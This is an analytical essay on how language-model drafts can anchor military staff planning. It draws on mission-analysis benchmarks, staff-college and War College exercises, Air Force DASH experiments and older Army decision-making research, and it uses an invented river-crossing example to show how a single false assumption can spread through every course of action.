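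A diagnosis in these experiments was usually a single label or number that a clinician could accept, reject or adjust. A military plan has an axis of attack, phases, timings, a reserve and dozens of assumptions, and a staff can copy each of them separately. The staff is less likely to accept the whole plan, because different officers will find fault with different parts. Copying is also harder to notice, as it was with the Indian writers who kept their own subjects while their descriptions changed.

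## How a model's account of the problem shapes the plan

A staff can reject every course of action a model proposes and still base its plan on the model's mistakes if the model also drafted the mission analysis. That analysis describes the problem, the facts and the enemy. The staff builds every course of action on this description, so one error in it can affect them all.

### Following one assumption through a plan

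Planners never know everything they need to, so they fill the gaps with assumptions. The joint doctrine quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War* requires an assumption to be logical, realistic and essential for planning to continue. Marine Corps University's *Assumptions* advises staffs to record each one and track it until they confirm or disprove it.

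Suppose a staff has to take a town across a river, and a model's draft lists the assumption "The northern bridge stays intact." The guess is reasonable because the enemy uses the bridge for its own supplies. An officer then condenses the draft for a briefing and writes "Armor can cross in the north" on the slide of facts. The bridge can carry tanks today, but the slide doesn't show that the plan depends on a guess that the enemy will leave it intact.

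Because the crossing appears to be solved, the hard part seems to be reaching the town before the enemy's reserve does, and the staff makes that its problem statement. According to *MDMP & Risk* (Barton, 2025), the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the criteria for comparing COAs should all describe the same few risks in different formats, and critical assumptions help shape all three. The staff therefore decides to compare COAs by how many hours the tanks need to reach the town.

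By that measure, a crossing on the engineers' own floating bridge looks poor because it adds a day, and a detour to the ford in the south looks poor too. The planners know how the staff will score the courses of action, so they never propose either option, and the floating bridge goes to another unit.

The staff then develops three COAs. In the first, the tanks cross the northern bridge at dawn while infantry holds the south. In the second, infantry crosses at night to clear the far bank and the tanks follow. In the third, helicopters land troops behind the town, a feint at the ford draws the reserve south, and the tanks cross in the north once the reserve has moved. These COAs differ in who attacks, when and how, so they would probably count as distinguishable, but all three send the tanks over the same bridge.

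Three COAs that depend on the same bridge give the commander far less to fall back on than three that use separate crossings, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bridge has a 70 percent chance of surviving, and each COA has an 80 percent chance of working if it does. Each COA then has a 56 percent chance of success (0.7 × 0.8). If the three used separate crossings with the same independent odds, the chance that all of them would fail would be 0.44³, or about 9 percent. With one shared bridge, it is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2³, or about 31 percent.

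Barton recommends writing the comparison criteria during mission analysis, before any course of action exists, to avoid bias. This stops planners from choosing criteria that favor a plan they already like, but it doesn't help when the criteria rest on a false assumption.

The staff may still miss the problem in the war game, because the bridge is now on its list of facts. Barton suggests that the staff post its critical assumptions on the wall and review them after every turn to find the points where the commander may have to depart from the main plan. Since the bridge isn't among those assumptions, nobody reviews it or prepares a branch plan for losing it. The attacking battalions won't learn of the risk from the final order either because, according to Marine Corps University, assumptions appear in operation plans but not in operation orders.

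An estimate of the enemy can enter the criteria even more directly, as a number. In Barton's example, a staff that expects the enemy reserve in 30 minutes should probably require every COA to have a hasty defense ready within that time. Suppose the staff anchored on a model's estimate of 30 minutes but would have estimated 60 on its own. A COA that needs 45 minutes would then miss a benchmark it would otherwise have met.

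Staffs made such mistakes long before language models. Military Strategy Magazine's *Assumptions a Fatal Oversight* blames much recent American trouble on a failure to discuss the assumptions behind decisions to use force. Field Manual 5-0 proposes spending 30 percent of available time on mission analysis and 20 percent on COA development, but according to the U.S. Army's *Planning*, staffs tend to jump straight to COAs. A model's draft could improve on a mission analysis that the staff would otherwise rush.

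When people write the problem statement and the risk estimate separately, the two may not match, which Barton treats as evidence that the staff worked in isolation. A model that writes both also removes this warning sign, because it will usually make them agree, including about the bridge.

No experiment has yet traced a false assumption from a model's draft to a staff's finished courses of action, so the evidence covers only separate parts of this process.

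### What models leave out

The most detailed test of models on mission analysis is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, October 2026). Planning experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with a packet of ten to twelve documents such as intelligence summaries, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. The packets contain some unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures, which a good brief should point out. The experts also wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail rubric items covering what a mission analysis of these crises should contain and specific mistakes it should avoid. Twenty models wrote briefs of up to 3,000 words, and another model graded them.

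The best performer, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements when a single document stated the answer, 49 percent when the model had to combine several facts, and only 33 percent when it had to infer a judgment that no document stated.

| Part of the mission analysis | Requirements met | Listed mistakes made |
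|---|---|---|
| Constraints and restraints | 72% | 21% |
| Known facts | 49% | 44% |
| Enemy and environment | 48% | 27% |
| Assumptions | 42% | 29% |
| Objectives and COA evaluation criteria | 39% | 37% |
| Commander's information requirements | 31% | 15% |

The models did best on constraints, which the documents largely spell out, and worse on the parts that guide later choices between courses of action. Giving a model more computation for reasoning made little difference to its score and did not always improve it.

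The 44 percent in the known-facts row matters most for the bridge. One mistake listed in the benchmark is presenting an attack's attribution to Iranian proxies as confirmed when the intelligence summary gives it only moderate confidence. A model that makes this kind of error has already stated an assessment as fact before any officer condenses the draft.

This figure is less reliable than the others. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked the grading model against four trained planners. The model found a mistake of the most serious kind in about 10 of 22 cases, while a majority of the planners found one in about 2. Confusingly worded items explain some of the gap, and the researchers corrected 13 of them before grading the main set. The model and the planners agreed much more often on ordinary requirements.

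When a brief failed to meet a requirement, the required content was missing 60 percent of the time and incorrect or unsupported less than 2 percent of the time. The true share of omissions may be higher, because the researchers sorted failures by keywords in the grader's explanations and could not classify 28 percent of them.

In one example, a crisis over Cuba, a table in the packet lists what outside partners have offered, including patrols from some governments and shelter for refugees from others. A brief by Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, cited the table three times but referred only to "willing regional partners" and never named the seven governments. Another brief by the same model did name them, so the word limit doesn't explain the omission. An officer who checked the citations would have found that they all pointed to the right source.

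In the same brief, the model also failed to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban regime, although it had the facts for the argument. It listed the regime's vulnerabilities in one section and called for releasing evidence of killings in another. A draft on the river crossing could likewise report enemy demolition teams under "threat" and the bridge under "routes" without connecting them.

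Omissions like these are hard to catch. An officer can spot a wrong sentence if he knows one fact that contradicts it, but to spot a missing one he needs to know what a complete analysis would contain, and he asked for the draft because he didn't have one. A fluent, well-organized draft also gives him little reason to reread 12 documents looking for gaps. The British breast-screening readers had a similar difficulty with cancers the AI failed to mark.

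The benchmark can't show that models do mission analysis worse than people, because it includes no briefs written by people. The researchers note that each one would have taken a planning team a week or more. An unaided staff might also score 62 percent, or only 40. The planners who checked the grading agreed with each other only moderately, which suggests their own briefs would have differed considerably.

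Part of the shortfall also comes from the 3,000-word limit. Without it, the average severity-weighted score rose by about 10 points on a scale where a perfect brief gets 100, and Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51 to 70. A staff could get a more complete draft by asking for a longer one, but it would have more text to check.

Three of the four researchers, including the lead author, work at Scale AI, which sells planning tools to the military. Low scores for unassisted models could help Scale AI sell systems built around those models. Meta, whose model ranked first, also bought a large stake in the company in 2025. However, Scale AI released the packets, the requirements and every graded brief, and Meta's model also ranked first when a Google model regraded the briefs.

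### When a ready answer replaces a question

The staff has to admit that it doesn't know whether the enemy has placed charges on the northern bridge before it can list this as an information requirement, a question the commander needs answered to make a particular decision. A patrol or a drone can then check the bridge.

AI advice seems to make people less likely to admit that they don't know something. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 online participants answered six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the color of a cartoon turtle. Participants could always decline to answer, and some could also consult an AI. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong.

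With no money at stake, people declined to answer between 17 and 44 percent of the questions without AI, depending on the experiment, and between 1 and 6 percent with it. With AI, they answered more questions but got fewer right, 9 percent instead of 28, so the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right without it. In the experiment that measured confidence, it rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people had AI.

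In three of the experiments, some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer and lost ten for each wrong one. With this incentive, people with AI asked for its advice less often when they had the choice, and they answered more accurately. They still declined no more than 8 percent of the questions, compared with 21 to 41 percent among people with the same incentive but no AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, and the effect was about as large. A planning tool that automatically fills in a blank form would create a similar situation.

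If this carries over to a staff, it would worsen the weakest part of the models' work. Models in MA-Bench met only 31 percent of the requirements about information the commander needs, and an officer reading a draft that looks complete may be less likely to add the missing questions. Claude Opus 5, for example, included a question about whether two naval groups would be available but didn't tie it to the recommendation that the answer should inform. Such a question looks complete on a slide, but the staff can't tell from it when they need the answer or what the answer would change.

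Film trivia is very different from military planning, however. A wrong answer about a turtle does little harm, and the researchers deliberately used an unreliable AI. When an AI is usually right, it may be better if fewer people say "I don't know", though Marcoccia and colleagues note that they haven't tested this case. Unlike the participants, staffs can also accept an uncertain answer as an assumption and assign someone to check it. This works as long as the answer stays labeled as an assumption, which it didn't in the case of the bridge.

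### Where students turned to the model

Officers at staff colleges have used models for mission analysis, the step where a false assumption spreads furthest. In the 2024–2025 academic year, the Marine Corps Command and Staff College gave a few students access to a language model tool in four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025) report in *Human-Machine Planning* that students were far more likely to use it early in the process, especially during mission analysis. They also used it more outside their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner than when he worked on artillery. In the largest exercise, where many students had jobs that matched their training, they often found its output redundant.

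Students therefore relied on the model most where they were least able to judge its answers. The inexperienced mammogram readers were in a similar position.

Chapa and Cantu see the pattern more favorably. They describe mission analysis as the time for divergent thinking, when a team should widen its view of the problem, and think a model can help by supplying ideas its members lack. Both readings could be right, since an artilleryman who knows nothing about supply will learn something from the model's draft but won't notice what it leaves out. The evidence comes from surveys and the vendor's usage records, without published figures, and nobody measured whether the teams with a model considered more possibilities. Students also often asked one another instead of the model, which limited its influence.

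At the Army's Command and General Staff College, two students had AI agents draft a complete mission analysis while 14 students did the same task by hand. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) describes a chain of four agents, each a language model with its own instructions and documents. The lead agent read the order and drafted the facts, assumptions, tasks and risks, while an intelligence agent covered the enemy and terrain. A third agent combined their work into a problem statement and proposed criteria for evaluating courses of action. The last agent turned the results into slides without access to the original documents.

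This arrangement lets an error spread the way the bridge assumption did. If the lead agent had treated the bridge as safe, the agent that proposed the criteria could have built on the error, and the agent that made the slides would have had no order or annex to check. The chain did lose some material, such as risk assessments, before the final brief, and the write-up attributes this to gaps in the agents' instructions.

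The AI team finished in two hours, including one hour to set up the agents, while the 14 students took about five hours. The write-up rates the AI brief as 60 percent equivalent to the human one, or 90 percent without the slides that depended on maps and graphics. It also describes the AI's problem and mission statements as clearer than the students'.

These ratings are weak evidence. Each team did the task once, there is no sign of independent or blind grading, and one of the article's two writers was a student at the college. The scale also defines 100 percent as an exact match with the human brief, so if both teams had assumed that a bridge would survive, their agreement would have raised the AI's score even if they were wrong. The time savings are more believable, although getting clear problem statements three hours early could also discourage a staff from writing its own.

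### Estimates of the enemy

Another student group at the same college used Claude to work out which of five possible plans an enemy corps was following. The group had no intelligence officer, so, like the Marine students, it was using the model for work outside its members' expertise. *Designing AI Integration* (Noll and McConnell, 2026) describes how the group gave Claude 40 reports from the exercise one at a time and had it assess, after each one, what the new evidence meant for the five plans.

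Claude's final report put the likelihood of an envelopment in the east at 60–65 percent and of an attack farther west at 30–35 percent, with the other possibilities at less than 5 percent. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the heavy bridging equipment on the western route, since an army that brings bridges to a route probably plans to cross there. They decided to keep Claude's assessment going as a contrary view and see which judgment later reports supported.

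The students noticed a clue the model had underrated and didn't simply defer to the model. The model's report also had strengths. It listed the bridging equipment as evidence for the western attack, included a warning not to discount that attack, and raised the possibility that the enemy was prepared to exploit success on either route. Noll and McConnell don't reveal which plan the enemy was following, so readers can't tell whether the students or the model weighed the evidence better. The exercise also had no group that worked unaided, so it can't show whether Claude shifted the students' views.

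The percentages could still mislead a staff that plans from them. If the staff designs all its COAs against the envelopment because the report labels that plan "most likely," it will have prepared for the wrong attack more than a third of the time, by the model's own figures. The plans below 5 percent are likely to drop out of discussion. The percentages also look like measurements, although Claude produced them by judging written reports, and the exercise didn't test whether outcomes it rates at 60 percent happen 60 percent of the time.

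### What neither the students nor the model raised

In July 2025, Army strategists in their basic course wrote policy proposals in response to a fictional Chinese cyberattack, with access to Donovan, Scale AI's planning system. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the students' final proposal was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation, so they had clearly not just copied it. But throughout the exercise, neither their work nor the model's output mentioned Taiwan, which is almost certainly relevant to a confrontation between the United States and China. The lead facilitator pointed out the omission at the end.

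Unlike the War College team that adopted a model's flawed plan later that month, these students rejected the model's answer, but they still missed what it had missed. A commander who saw the staff argue with the model and change its conclusion might reasonably, and in a sense correctly, take that as proof of independent thought.

Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that language models can't make the leap to a consideration absent from their inputs, however people prompt them, but the exercise doesn't support so broad a claim. Neither the scenario nor the students' papers mentioned Taiwan, and Donovan's failure to mention it in one session is weak evidence of how it or a newer model would answer if someone asked which regional interests were missing. The class might also have left out Taiwan without Donovan, since the facilitator had seen student proposals omit it ever since it faded from the news.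 Wilcox and Metcalf themselves call their evidence anecdotal, but it does show that adding a model to a group doesn't guarantee that someone will notice what the group has missed.

### Rival accounts of the problem at US Forces Japan

The way planners at US Forces Japan headquarters used models exposed a weakness in their account of the problem. Denzel, a Marine planner there, describes in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not* (2026) how they tried to define the command's purpose. The command has to keep forces ready, manage the alliance with Japan, carry out policy and support diplomacy, and different authorities oversee these jobs.

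The planners had models, including a version of Claude, write several accounts of the command's roles and missions. Each account organized the work neatly but failed at a different point, usually because it treated one role as the main purpose and played down another. A staff that had asked for only one account could have adopted it without noticing the distortion. By comparing several, the planners could ask why each had failed, and they concluded that no single purpose covered the whole command. The commander accepted their recommendation of three roles with separate missions.

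Competing accounts of a problem used to take so much work that staffs rarely produced more than one or two. Here a model made them so easy to produce that planners could throw them away, and the planners gained more from the drafts' failures than from their answers. This is good evidence that a model's account of a problem doesn't have to narrow a plan.

It is still the account of one closely involved planner, with no comparison to a team that worked without AI. Denzel has also seen staffs accept a coherent AI recommendation in place of a decision. He warns that tidy drafts can hide choices nobody has made, because a model will fit an unusual mission into standard doctrine so smoothly that the commander never sees the misfit. His planners presumably caught the misfit because they knew the command's work well. An officer using the model outside his specialty would have more trouble seeing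 where its account of the problem is wrong.

Comparing accounts also reveals only the points on which they differ. The planners in Japan found their problem because each draft favored a different role. Three accounts of the river crossing could differ on the enemy's reserve, the timing and the value of the town, and the staff could learn a lot from comparing them. But if all three took the northern bridge for granted, the comparison would not reveal that assumption.

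## Whether a model's draft worsens the habit of one favored course of action

A model's draft can narrow a staff's choice only if the staff would otherwise have considered more than one course of action (COA). Army researchers observed staffs planning for two decades before language models existed, and they often saw a staff settle on one COA early and keep it. Fallesen (1993) reviewed this work for the U.S. Army Research Institute in *Overview of Army Tactical Planning Performance Research* and noted that when staffs do produce three COAs, people sometimes call them the "best," the "look-alike" and the "throw-away."

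Fallesen doesn't say how common this is, but ShadowBox Training's *RPD*, a former officer's memoir, describes the custom from experience. By unwritten rule, the staff presented its preferred COA as the middle option, a practice the officer calls "a kabuki dance". Once, the battalion commander picked the wild option instead because he thought it would surprise the enemy, and the unit did poorly in that day's field exercise. A throw-away COA can therefore be worse than no alternative, because the commander may choose it.

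### What observers saw before language models

The table lists the studies in Fallesen's review that bear most directly on the habit.

| Who planned | How researchers observed them | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| A battalion command group in an exercise at Fort Hood | Observers recorded the talk and classified each decision | Took options one at a time, or decided automatically, in 26 of 27 decisions |
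| A battalion staff on three missions at the National Training Center | One observer with a data-collection form | Considered two options on two missions and one on the third; only one was feasible each time |
| A division staff in a five-day command post exercise | Evaluators used an Army method for scoring headquarters | Considered one COA in three of seven planning cycles and two in the other four |
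| Two colonels playing a corps commander and his operations officer | Researchers analyzed what they said as they planned | Developed at most two plans, the second a revision of the first |
| Eight staff college instructors and eight students | A controlled planning task | Chose the first COA they had developed in every case observed |
| Israeli commanders in the 1973 Yom Kippur War | Reports and interviews after the war | Compared alternatives before deciding in only one case; otherwise adopted the first one raised |

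These studies are small, and some are weaker evidence than they look. The 27 decisions at Fort Hood came from obstacle planning, so many were choices within a plan rather than between whole COAs. The researchers included Gary Klein, a psychologist who theorized that experts usually work with one option, and they were looking for such decisions. The division exercise is better evidence because the evaluators counted COAs, but it covers one headquarters for five days.

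The two colonels wrote a second plan very similar to the first even though they knew this violated their instructions, so ignorance of doctrine doesn't explain the habit. The Fort Hood researchers suspected that people find it more natural to work on a single option, and that staffs sometimes see no benefit in producing others.

Pascual and Henderson also studied the question under more controlled conditions, observing how UK command staff carry out decision strategies in simulated environments. Their work was part of a four-year program at Britain's Defence Research Agency.

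The Army's lessons-learned center compiled results from about 20 division and corps exercises in 1992. Three-quarters of the units wrongly predicted the outcome of close operations, the fighting with the enemy forces nearest them, and three-quarters did not develop concepts for what would come next. These results show how risky it can be to rely on one course of action, although they don't include a count of courses of action.

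Fallesen's counts are more than 30 years old, but planners still face pressure to work from one COA. *Making Good Decisions on Time* (2022), a practitioner's article published by From the Green Notebook, describes a COA directed by the commander as a common way to save time, but one that works well only when the enemy acts as the plan assumes.

### Whether an early favorite does harm

Fallesen did not think early decisions were the problem. Largely because of two experiments, he recommended that the Army stop telling staffs to avoid them.

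In one study, he and his colleagues gave 14 pairs of officers two ready-made COAs for a division and asked them to choose one and justify it. Thirteen pairs reached a conclusion earlier than doctrine prescribes, and the researchers found no penalty for doing so. Ten pairs had to follow a set procedure. In five of those, at least one officer changed his mind before the final decision, and four of the five pairs moved to the COA the researchers considered correct.

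In the other, Lussier (1992) asked groups of officers to solve a problem about buying, staffing and scheduling a training device. Groups told to pick a candidate solution quickly and then work out the details produced much better solutions than groups that compared options side by side or followed their own method. Lussier thinks an early decision suits problems where the solution is a detailed plan, because it leaves the group more time to refine the plan. A river crossing is that kind of problem, although his groups did not face an enemy.

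Early views of the enemy were harder to change. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989) asked 21 students at the Army's intelligence school to predict which route an enemy would take, then gave them new reports. Each update had three items that favored a northern route, three that favored a southern one and nine that favored neither. The students generally grew more confident in their first prediction, whichever route they had chosen. They gave less weight to evidence against it and sometimes dismissed that evidence as enemy deception.

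An early favorite therefore seems to do little harm as long as planners can still give it up. A model's draft would make the habit worse if it was harder to abandon than the planners' own first idea, or if it was a worse idea to begin with. The division had only one option in three of its seven planning cycles, so a draft could not have reduced the number of options in those cycles.

### How a finished draft could make the habit worse

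In two of the studies in the table, planners almost always adopted the first option anyone raised. If staffs treat a model's draft the same way, whoever writes the prompt strongly influences the plan. The draft can also be ready before the staff meets, so an intelligence officer who would have proposed a southern option has to argue against a complete northern plan that everyone has read.

A finished draft also lets planners skip the work that usually reveals a plan's weak points. In a staff college exercise, Thordsen and colleagues (1991) saw planners test an idea by tracing its consequences further and further ahead. When the planners found a flaw, they went back to an earlier point and tried another branch. A planner who discovers that fuel can't reach the far bank by noon might return to the choice of crossing site and consider the southern one. A model's draft already has every step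 filled in, so the staff can read to the end without reconsidering the choice of site.

Good planners seem to put a lot of effort into this kind of search. MacMillan, Entin and Serfaty had three retired generals rate the planning of 26 officers. The higher-rated officers identified more potential problems, prepared more contingency plans and were less confident about the outcome. If a draft looks finished, a staff has less reason to look for problems or prepare contingency plans.

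Models also let a staff produce throw-away COAs with almost no effort. When a weak alternative took hours to write, the staff had a reason to ask the commander to direct a single COA openly. The alternative would probably also look thin, which warned the commander that nobody had taken it seriously. A model can add phases, timings and a list of risks to a weak alternative in under a minute. The commander then sees three equally polished plans and can't tell which one the staff has examined. Nobody has measured how often this happens, but a staff that already writes alternatives only to satisfy the process has an obvious reason to hand that job to a model.

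### The War College game of July 18, 2025

The best-known case of a staff holding on to a model's plan comes from a war game at the US Army War College, in a course for officers who serve on theater army staffs. Wilcox and Metcalf report that one team had access to Donovan, running on GPT-4o. The organizers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of what they had seen in earlier experiments. The players asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed, while the game was still in an early phase.

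The model's recommendation looked sound but ignored limits on resources, a flaw the players recognized thirty minutes into the game. One of them still deferred to the model, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the bias delayed the changes the team needed to make and nearly caused it to lose.

Wilcox and Metcalf call this both anchoring and automation bias. The remark fits automation bias better, because the player had the contrary evidence in front of him when he made it. It is less clear that the team was anchored, because they don't compare its plan with one from a similar team that had a different draft or none. The remark is also ambiguous, since the player may have been explaining why the team had accepted the plan rather than arguing that it should keep it.

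Unaided staffs overlook resources too. The 14 pairs of officers in Fallesen's experiment missed 78 percent of the facts that experts thought they needed, including standard logistical loads. Nobody can say whether thirty minutes was slow without knowing how often unaided teams in this game make the same mistake and how long they take to notice it. Wilcox and Metcalf also set out to warn against uncritical use of AI, so they had reason to choose a striking example.

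This case is a counterexample to the assumption that officers will drop a model's plan once they see what is wrong with it. Because it is a single uncontrolled case, it can't show how often officers keep such a plan, or whether the team would have done better without Donovan.

Researchers at the college had already found weaknesses in the tool. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long war game in late May in which Donovan estimated movement times from its data instead of calculating them and couldn't reason reliably about geography. The program that paid for the software licenses could not pay for improvements, so the problems remained. A newer model with access to planning software might well have caught the resource problem, but better models could also make players more inclined to trust the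 output.

### How a model could relieve it

A model can quickly draft serious alternatives as well as throw-away COAs. The division in the table never considered more than two COAs in a planning cycle. A staff that can get a southern attack, a night infiltration and a siege worked out in a few minutes no longer has to drop them for lack of time.

A major who proposed the northern attack may defend it to protect his reputation, and a captain may hesitate to criticize it. Neither has much reason to protect a plan that came from a model. The planners at US Forces Japan threw away one draft after another and learned from the flaws in each.

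However, the lack of a human author also means that nobody present can explain why the plan pauses the armor after the crossing. A human author can say that he expected the fuel trucks to need six hours, and a colleague can then correct the figure. For this reason, Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to "own" their plans and advise them to stop using the model when they no longer understand the larger concept. The War College player did not need to defend his own judgment, but he relied on the machine's authority instead. Whether a missing author makes a plan easier to discard probably depends on how much the staff trusts the tool, but no experiment has tested this with planners.

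### What the Air Force experiments measured

The strongest figures in favor of machine options come from the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH), a series of Air Force experiments in 2025. *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that in the second experiment, DASH-2, human staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The tools were therefore about 400 times as fast per course of action.

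Some of the machine COAs would not have worked. The general who described the results said the errors were subtle, such as failing to allow for the right kind of sensor in particular weather. Finding such errors takes an expert. The developers had only two weeks to build their tools, so the error rate is weak evidence of what a finished product could do.

The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes a smaller task than "COA" suggests. The tools had to determine the best available weapon system to destroy an identified target. The software was about as accurate as the human crews, which is consistent with the general's remark if the crews also proposed some options that wouldn't work. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At one minute per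 solution, an officer would need about five hours to read one company's solutions to a single problem.

In DASH-3, which came closer to planning, military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that evaluators judged 97 percent of the best tool's COAs to be viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the human COAs, which typically took about 19 minutes.

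This compares the best of several tools with typical human performance. Results for an average tool or the best human crew could differ considerably. The conditions also favored the software. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, the officer in charge of the experiment gave several reasons for caution. Most participants knew air operations but faced problems in several domains, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of new material and worked under deliberate time pressure. The company with the best tool had cleaned up the data and spreadsheets beforehand for its software to use. The officer also said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating COAs is only one of 13 steps toward a plan that a force can execute.

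The 48 percent figure also describes individual COAs, while a staff needs only one that works. If three human COAs each had an independent 48 percent chance of being viable, at least one would be viable about 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.52³). In practice the chance would be lower, because COAs from the same crew share assumptions. The crew would also still have to pick out a viable one.

Some of the tools may not have been language models. Henley mentions language models only in a passage about hallucinations (false or irrelevant output), and other kinds of software can match weapons to targets or plan routes. A program that searches systematically through routes and aircraft might produce more varied options than a chatbot, so good results from DASH may not apply to GenAI.mil or Donovan.

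Neither experiment tested anchoring. DASH-2 compared crews with and without machine help on speed, quantity and quality, but the published results don't show whether the crews' final choices moved toward the machine's suggestions. One DASH-3 participant, an Air Force lieutenant, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" and said the AI gave her team "a solid starting point to build from." That may be true for a routine problem. But if the missing 20 percent includes a better direction of attack, a team that starts from the draft and improves its details may never find it.

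### Three names for one plan

The DASH scores also don't show how much choice the machines offered. Viability is a property of a single COA, so ten copies of one good plan would all pass. Suppose a planner asks a model for three COAs for the river crossing and gets these, which are invented for illustration:

- Iron Hammer: "After a heavy artillery preparation, the armored brigade crosses in the north and seizes the town from the rear. Infantry fixes the enemy in the south."
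- Swift Current: "Using speed and surprise, tanks force the upstream crossing at dawn, bypass resistance and isolate the town from behind. Light forces contain the southern bank."
- Closed Fist: "Jamming blinds enemy command posts. Infantry feigns an attack in the south, and the armored brigade then strikes through the weakened northern sector into the town's rear."

The courses of action have different names, verbs and opening moves, but they look more alike once someone writes down who does what and where. For example, the river flows south, so "upstream" means north.

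| | Iron Hammer | Swift Current | Closed Fist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Armored brigade | Armored brigade | Armored brigade |
| Crossing | North | North | North |
| Objective | Rear of the town | Rear of the town | Rear of the town |
| Infantry in the south | Holds | Holds | Pretends to attack |
| Opening move | Artillery | Surprise at dawn | Jamming |

Iron Hammer and Swift Current are the same COA with a different start. Closed Fist is harder to classify, because a successful feint could draw defenders away from the crossing. Staffs might disagree about whether it is distinguishable.

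Thick minefields on the far bank in the north would stop the armor in all three COAs, with or without the feint. If the commander changed his mind the night before, switching from Iron Hammer to Closed Fist would mean new tasks for the infantry and the jammers, while moving the attack south would mean relocating a brigade, its bridges and its fuel. All three COAs therefore commit him to putting his armor in the same place.

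Human staffs also write COAs that are nearly the same, but a model can easily word them so differently that the similarity is hard to notice. Asking for more COAs doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Suppose a model writes ten, and eight cross the river in the north, one crosses in the south and one avoids the river. The set contains three real choices, which is more than many staffs produce. But if the staff has time to examine only three, picked at random, the chance that all three go north is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or about 47 percent. To be sure of examining all three choices, someone would first have to sort the ten by main effort.

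It is still unknown how often real models do this with COAs. Models tend to give similar answers to open-ended requests, which is a reason to expect it, but neither DASH account reports how much the machine options differed. Some of the 300 solutions to a single targeting problem could have been small variations on the same match.

### When each case holds

A staff that would have planned from only one course of action (COA), a northern one for example, benefits from a model's southern alternative even if it is mediocre, because the commander can see what choosing the northern plan would give up. But an early draft could hurt a staff that would have developed three serious COAs, by turning two of them into variations on the first.

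The time available for checking matters too. A crew that writes three COAs in 16 minutes has already thought about them. If an officer needs 15 minutes to check a machine's COA, checking ten takes two and a half hours, however quickly the machine wrote them. A hurried staff will probably check the one it likes and leave the rest as throw-aways. The tool is more useful for problems like those in DASH-2, where software or a specialist can quickly test whether a weapon can reach and destroy its target, than for a whole operation, which has no test that quick.

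The wording of the commander's request also matters. A staff asked for three COAs can submit Iron Hammer, Swift Current and Closed Fist, but these wouldn't satisfy a request for three different main efforts. For that, the planner has to give the model three separate tasks, and even a staff that strongly favors the north has to work out where the armor would go in the south.

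## Whether recognition-primed decision theory justifies planning from one machine option

A commander might object that good officers don't need three main efforts. Gary Klein's recognition-primed decision (RPD) model gives this objection some support. Klein argues that experienced people seldom compare options. They recognize a situation, think of one workable action and test it by imagining how it would go. If experts work from one option, and a language model can write one in seconds, it may seem that a hurried staff can safely plan from its draft.

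### From cues to action

Klein's (1993) account in *Decision Making in Action* begins with cues, the details an experienced person notices, such as the color of smoke or how fast a fire is spreading. The cues fit a pattern the person has met many times, so he recognizes the situation as typical. This recognition gives him a sensible goal, a sense of which cues to watch, expectations about what should happen next, and one action that usually works.

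The person then imagines carrying out the action, which Klein calls mental simulation. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)*, he may then adopt the action, modify it, reassess the situation or move on to another action. He considers actions one at a time and stops at the first that is good enough.

The model has three variants. In the simplest, the situation is familiar and the person takes the usual action almost at once. In the second, the situation is unclear, so he first diagnoses it by finding a pattern that fits or a story that explains the cues. In the third, he understands the situation but doubts that the usual action will work, so he mentally simulates it before acting.

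Expectations matter because people discover that they have misread a situation when what they expected doesn't happen. One fire officer in Klein's research sprayed water where he thought the seat of the fire was and waited for white smoke, a sign that a fire is going out. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to doubt that he had the right location. Another officer led his crew into a burning house and hosed the flames at the back. The water had little effect, and the house became very hot and quiet. He didn't understand what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. The officer credited a sixth sense, but the researchers think he reacted to a mismatch between the heat, the sound and the effect of the water, which normally go together.

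### What fire officers, chess players and naval crews did

Both cases come from *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988), a study for the US Army. The researchers interviewed 26 fire officers, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 32 difficult incidents. In an account on the USDA Forest Service website, one of the researchers recalls that each officer claimed never to have made any decisions.

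The researchers divided the incidents into 156 decision points where at least two actions were possible. At 127 of them (81 percent), the officer recognized the situation and took the action that went with it. Officers deliberately compared options at 18 points and had to invent an option at 11. They made about four-fifths of the decisions in less than a minute.

The researchers also looked for cases in which an officer received options from someone else and chose among them. They found none, so the study provides little evidence about people who start from an outside proposal. The researchers did not judge whether the officers decided correctly, and some had made errors. The interviews relied on memory, and at some decision points the researchers had to suggest what else the officer could have done.

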